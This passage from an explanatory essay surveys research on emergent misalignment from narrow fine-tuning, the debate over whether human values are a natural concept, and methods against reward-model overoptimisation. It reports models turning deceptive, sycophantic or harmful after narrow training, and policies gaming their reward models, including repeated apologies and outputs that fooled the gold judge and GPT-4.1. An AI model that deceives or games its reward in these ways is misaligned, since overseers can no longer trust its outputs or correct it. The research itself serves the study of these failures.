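*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues which found that networks learn the general rule more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues also studied which questions get harmful answers after narrow training. The model's activations on each test question, recorded before any narrow training, explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were afterwards. Harmlessness in the pretrained model was also correlated with harmlessness after narrow training, but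 only at about 0.3. The questions that got harmful answers varied with the narrow dataset, so existing structure did not determine everything.

In one control, they trained models on chemistry answers written by people, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from damage to earlier safety training, which almost any further training can cause.

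Nadaf looked for the general representation inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model read the same responses twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in activations came from the description. In each of four subjects, including medicine and code, Nadaf kept the four main directions in which the activations differed. These sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

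Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, without further training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The second experiment is more convincing. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there was little left to spread. Nadaf also started from a model already trained to follow instructions, so the directions may not come from pretraining. In Nadaf's runs with code, the models trained on the educational version misbehaved slightly more often than those trained on plain insecure code, the reverse of the original finding. The evidence for a shared representation is therefore stronger than the evidence that a model infers bad intent from bad code.

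### Is there one scale from good to bad?

If a model placed all conduct on a single scale, narrow training would move every kind of bad behaviour together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this with eight models, 13 training datasets and about 400 test questions for each of eight behaviours. They excluded questions about the subject of the training data. If a behaviour occurs at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its shift is

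(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that training used up. A rise from 60% to 77%, for example, is a shift of 0.425. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for four of the models.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.730 | 0.643 |
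| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.320 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.271 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but otherwise hardly changed, which a single scale of misalignment cannot explain. The usual measure of emergent misalignment, the share of bad answers to the eight original questions, accounted for about 60% of the variation in these behavioural profiles. Most of the change is therefore shared across many behaviours, but a large part is not.

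These figures have weaknesses. The models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before the narrow training, so the deception test may be measuring something milder than deception. Ministral also lost general ability, which can make answers look worse without any change in values. An eighth model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed (0.001), but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached too little of its unusual architecture. They did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

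A model's description of itself can also differ from its behavior. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained separately on six kinds of bad data. The model gave harmful answers after each kind of training. It was also shown descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked to pick the one more like itself. It picked the misaligned one at least 96% of the time after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice on extreme sports, but always picked the aligned one after training on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice.

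In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model, although probes for each worked across models. This is evidence that models have several general representations of conduct rather than one. The earlier finding that a preference probe can change sign when a model plays an evil character also supports this. If reward models share this structure, comparisons about one kind of harm could affect scores for others, but not uniformly. These studies did not test this in reward models.

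### Are human values a natural concept?

These experiments bear on an older disagreement about whether a capable model will learn human values well enough for a little feedback to pick them out. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the optimistic argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about trees, but it would be hard to identify the trees in it. But neural networks trained on pictures often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees.

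Wentworth explains this with the idea of a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. Noise wipes out information about a molecule's exact position in a tree before it can have a detectable effect at a distance, but the tree's general shape and species still help to predict other things. A system that has to predict a lot with limited capacity should therefore learn such concepts, whatever its architecture. Wentworth expects "human" to be one of them and human values to be part of it, as branching patterns are part of "tree". He put the chance that predictive training gives networks a simple internal representation of human values at about 70%.

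Feedback would then only need to get the network to use this representation. Any set of labels is an imperfect proxy for what people value, and with enough clean data a network could learn the labelling process, including its mistakes. But if the labels are noisy and the network already has a simple representation of human values, using that representation may be the easiest way to fit the labels. The labels must be good enough to indicate human values but not so good that the network learns the details of how people produced them, and Wentworth grants that such labels may not exist. He gave this second step a 10% to 20% chance if the first succeeds, and the whole path about 10% in the short term. He expected the main failure to be that people would select a system because it looked as though it worked.

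Wentworth has since narrowed the first claim. He now thinks that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less certain that human values themselves are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the opposing view, which has two parts. His *Complexity of value* (2016) describes the first: an AI that had to act well without learning anything more from humans would need preferences that contain a lot of information and can't be reduced to a short rule. The second is that value is fragile, which the Alignment Forum's entry compares to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. A system with every human value except the desire for novelty might fill the future with one ideal experience, repeated forever. Yudkowsky argues that such values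 are products of our particular evolution, so other minds have no reason to arrive at them independently.

The first part is compatible with Wentworth's argument. Trees are complicated too, and a language model has already learned an enormous amount about people. The disagreement is over whether an approximately correct concept stays approximately correct when a system optimises hard for it.

How much harm a reward does by omitting something people value depends partly on how values combine. Suppose a system divides ten units of effort among ten things people value, and its reward leaves one of them out. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, an even split gives the maximum of 10, and moving the omitted item's unit equally to the other nine gives 9.49, a loss of 5%. If total value is the product of the ten amounts, extreme optimisation that moves the whole unit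 reduces total value to zero. Light optimisation that moves only a tenth of the unit reduces total value by just 0.6%.

The findings on reward models fit Wentworth's narrower claim better than the original one. Llama and Gemma both learned the concepts of love and freedom but ranked them differently, and the gap grew with model size. It should have shrunk if larger models were converging on the same values. This evidence is not decisive, because what a model ranks as the greatest thing may differ from what it has learned about what people value. Emergent misalignment supports the mechanism Wentworth relies on, since training on narrow data drew on general representations the model already had. But that training used them to generalize in the wrong direction. It would also be harder to pick out several partly separate representations with noisy labels than a single one.

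None of these experiments tests fragility, because none optimised a system hard against an inherited value. The closest evidence is the drop in quality under overoptimisation. It fits Yudkowsky's argument, but the damage so far has been limited to padded answers and robots opening the wrong drawer.

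## Can training make a reward model extend the right concept?

Attempts to repair reward models also give evidence about what the models have learned. If a few well-chosen examples correct a model's errors in many unfamiliar cases, the model has probably gained a concept or begun to use one it already had. If every new exploit needs its own examples, developers are only patching individual failures. The rerun of the *Humans* game produced both outcomes. Training on 40 edited frames reduced the model's reliance on the score bar in unseen levels, but training on 720 examples of the exploit did not.

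### Pairs that differ in one respect

Ordinary comparisons often can't separate the effects of features that vary together. In the earlier example, any weights on correctness and confidence that add up to 3 fit the data equally well. Adding comparisons between answers that differ by one unit in correctness but not in confidence would determine both weights. If labellers prefer the more correct answer 95% of the time, the weight on correctness must be about 3, so the weight on confidence must be about 0.

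Such pairs are rare in ordinary data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write them. Their method, CROME, has the language model list the attributes that make an answer to a particular question good, such as accuracy or relevance, and then rewrite an answer to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model trains on the original and the rewrite as an ordinary pair.

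To teach the reward model what to ignore, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so differences in length or format shouldn't affect the scores. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance. If the gap between the two scores is Δ, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69. At a gap of 2 it is 1.13. A reward model could satisfy these ties just by noticing that both answers are off topic, and still prefer long answers to the right question. Only tests on other data can rule that out.

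The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback with and without the extra pairs. They also compared CROME with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions. These are the results on RewardBench for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B:

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Harder chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
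| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of CROME's advantage over RRM was in safety, and it did worse than RRM on the harder chat comparisons.

reWordBench is a better test of transfer. It changes the RewardBench examples in 23 ways that keep their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. CROME was not deliberately trained on any of these changes. A version of CROME that reads both answers together beat RRM on 21 of the 23. But its accuracy fell 19.8% from the original examples, while RRM's fell 21.5%, so most of its lead on the reworded examples came from its higher accuracy on the originals. CROME still loses too much accuracy under these changes to have a structured concept of quality.

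The results under optimisation are encouraging but limited. GPT-4 compared the responses that CROME and an ordinary reward model selected by best-of-n. With 4 samples, CROME's choice won 28% of the comparisons and lost 14%. With 32 samples, it won 45% and lost 22%. Srivastava and colleagues see the growing lead as a sign of robustness to rare misleading features, which are more likely to appear in large samples. However, CROME won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at both sizes, and its lead grew only because there were fewer ties. Best-of-32 is also a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats, which is too little to show whether true quality would fall under stronger optimisation.

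Ties made from unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. That the best kind of tie depended on the test looks partly like patching, although every kind did better than no ties.

CROME's main requirement is a language model to write the pairs, but it need not be a very strong one. When the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote them, accuracy on reworded examples was 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training. The larger limitation is that this language model also determines what counts as quality, so the new pairs won't teach the reward model any attribute the language model overlooks. The rewrites are also imperfect, since making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer.

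### Staying close to the pretrained model

The remedy that Le and colleagues propose, representation anchoring, adds no examples. It relies on the idea that pretraining has already produced features that work across datasets, and that training on one preference dataset distorts them. During training, a frozen copy of the pretrained model reads the same responses as the reward model. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂,

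loss = preference loss + λ [D(y₁) + D(y₂)],

where D is the average squared difference between the two networks' final-layer states, taken over the tokens of the response. The constant λ sets how much a change in these states costs. The frozen copy is no longer needed after training.

Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other ways of training on a weaker model's labels. The 60 comparisons are not independent, because two of the three measures are identical whenever a student does at least as well as its teacher on the source dataset. Some improvements were large. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful beat its teacher by 8.2 points with anchoring and by 1.5 without it.

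On average, anchoring reduced the shortfall on unseen datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, close to the 5.2-point shortfall of ordinary models trained on correct labels from the source dataset. Anchoring made transfer worse in one case, where a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 roughly matched its teacher on Anthropic Helpful without anchoring but scored 2.6 points below it with anchoring. The student stayed below its teacher at every anchoring strength and layer that Le and colleagues tried. If two groups of labellers mean different things by "helpful", staying close to the pretrained model can't determine which meaning applies.

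Simpler ways of limiting change also helped. These are the gains over the teacher for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3:

| Training method | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring | 8.2 | 7.9 |

This is fairly good evidence that some of the transfer comes from pretrained features, since none of these methods adds information about preferences. But anchoring should also preserve unwanted preferences from pretraining, such as the Llama models' leaning towards "freedom". Anchoring adds about 14% to training time and requires no extra computation to run the reward model.

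### New labels in every round

Developers can also wait for a policy to find the reward model's errors, then collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. The logarithmic benefit that Gao and colleagues estimated for repeated rounds follows from their reinforcement learning law. If k rounds together cover a distance d, each covers d/k and adds

(d/k) (α − β ln(d/k))

to the gold reward. Multiplying by k gives the total:

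d(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

The last term is the benefit of relabelling. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single round covering a distance of 20 raises the gold reward by 5.0. Splitting the same distance into four rounds adds 6.9 more.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- α and β stay the same in every round.
- Distances add up from one round to the next.
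- Each round continues from the policy that the previous round produced.
- The law still holds over short distances, although its slope is infinite at zero.

Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to fail after too many rounds, because it would otherwise imply unlimited gains. Under the estimate, k rounds that each stop at their peak would produce k times the gain of one round.

In this calculation, relabelling only patches the reward model. Each new reward model is accurate near the current policy, but its errors grow at the same rate as before as the policy moves away. If the reward model learned a better concept from the new labels, β would fall from round to round.

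Relabelling did somewhat more than this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where overoptimization shrank from round to round. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller reward model trained on the results. The best approach pooled the comparisons from every round, so the last reward model had four times as much data as the first. But later rounds beat the first even when the amount of data stayed constant, so quantity alone doesn't explain why the new comparisons helped.

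There were still signs of patching. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved well beyond the responses in the latest data, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable option. Continuing from the previous policy, as the estimate by Gao and colleagues assumes, was the least reliable, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model was hard to recover.

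Patching may still be enough. A reward model only has to be right about responses that the policy is likely to produce, and in *Humans* a patched reward supported nearly perfect play although it still followed the score bar. Each round of patching requires new labels and new training. The labellers also have to recognise exploits, which becomes harder as the policy's work becomes harder to judge.

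### Updating the reward model without new labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to avoid collecting new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's final-layer states for each response as an extra input. A small attention module condenses these states into one vector and mixes it with the reward model's internal state before the reward head.

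After every policy update, R2M updates only the reward model's attention module and reward head. In the chat experiments, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. R2M then trains with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second loss term increases the differences between the eight scores.

R2M raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. For a smaller policy that summarised Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the policy's states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.4%, so the states contain useful information.

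R2M's weakness is that its new labels come from the reward model's own scores. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned this and kept apologising until training collapsed. They use the case to explain overoptimization, not to test R2M. R2M might well make such an error worse, because if an apology gets the highest score in its group, the method labels it as preferred and trains the reward model to favour it.

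The policy's states could help detect exploits. In a sample the researchers sorted by hand, states for exploiting and normal responses had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.67 among exploiting responses and 0.75 among normal ones. But someone still has to identify which group is exploiting. The researchers also prove that giving the reward model these states as extra input lowers an upper bound on its error, but only if the combined states already resemble those of an ideal response, which is what the method needs to achieve.

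R2M adds little computation, but it requires access to the policy's internal states. The accuracy gain was on the dataset that supplied the training prompts, so it is not evidence of transfer to unfamiliar data.

### Hiding part of a checklist

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the judge unchanged and tries to make its errors harder to exploit. At each training step, the method removes a random share of the checklist items for each prompt but always keeps at least three. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining items, so the comparison between them stays fair. Testing uses the full checklist.

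Suppose item k has weight w_k, and a response exceeds its group's average on that item by δ_k. If each item drops out with probability f, the response's lead over the group has

average = (1 − f) Σ w_k δ_k and variance = f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k².

One response might lead by 4 points on a single item with a weight of 4, while another leads by 1 point on each of four items. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted item therefore gives a noisier training signal than an answer that is better in many ways. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not claim to have established the mechanism.

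The table shows the average gold score late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Subject and policy size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
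| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the gold score of the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have given a better policy than either dropout run produced late in training. But finding the peak takes regular checks by the gold judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, while dropout needs no extra judgements.

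Removing too many items also does harm. In medicine, 60% dropout gave a slightly lower gold score than no dropout. Several items may also state nearly the same requirement, and if three do, 50% dropout removes all of them only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar items together improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every policy size.

None of this improves the judge's concept. In both science runs with the largest policy, the training judge accepted some items that the gold judge rejected. These were 37.3% of all checklist items without dropout and 29.5% with 50% dropout. Both runs used the same judge, so the difference comes from what the policy learned to write.

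### More data, larger models and written reasoning

The most general remedy is a better reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduce overoptimization, as Coste and colleagues also note, but the benefit of adding data falls off sharply, and it is unclear how much of that benefit comes from more varied prompts.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. Written reasoning is a clear exception, so an ordinary accuracy test is not always enough to choose a reward model.

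Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. Some learned to give a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then rewarded for matching its scores. On ordinary held-out responses, the two kinds of judge differed only modestly in their agreement with the gold judge.

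The difference between direct and reasoning judges was much larger when policies were trained against them. Gold reward fell for policies trained against the direct judges, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters, while a policy trained against a reasoning judge with only 4 billion reached high gold scores. But as in the experiments mentioned earlier, it did so by fooling the gold judge too, rather than by giving better answers. The same kind of output also fooled GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark.

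The result is still informative about extrapolation because the reasoning judge's scores continued to agree with the gold judge's on outputs far from its training data, which would be unlikely with a piecewise fit. The reasoning judge seems to have learned a rule that transfers, but the rule was the gold judge's way of judging, including its weaknesses. Follow-up experiments support this reading. Reasoning judges trained without examples of the gold judge's reasoning did not get the same results, and neither did direct judges given checklists written by the gold judge. Longer reasoning produced policies with higher gold scores.

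This suggests that training data should include the reasons behind verdicts as well as the verdicts. Running a reasoning judge takes a lot of compute, because it has to write out its reasoning for every response the policy produces. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to run the reasoning judges and another 32 to train the policy, for about 120 hours per full run. More reasoning of the same kind also can't correct a mistake that the gold judge shares. Correcting it requires labels from a source that doesn't make that mistake.
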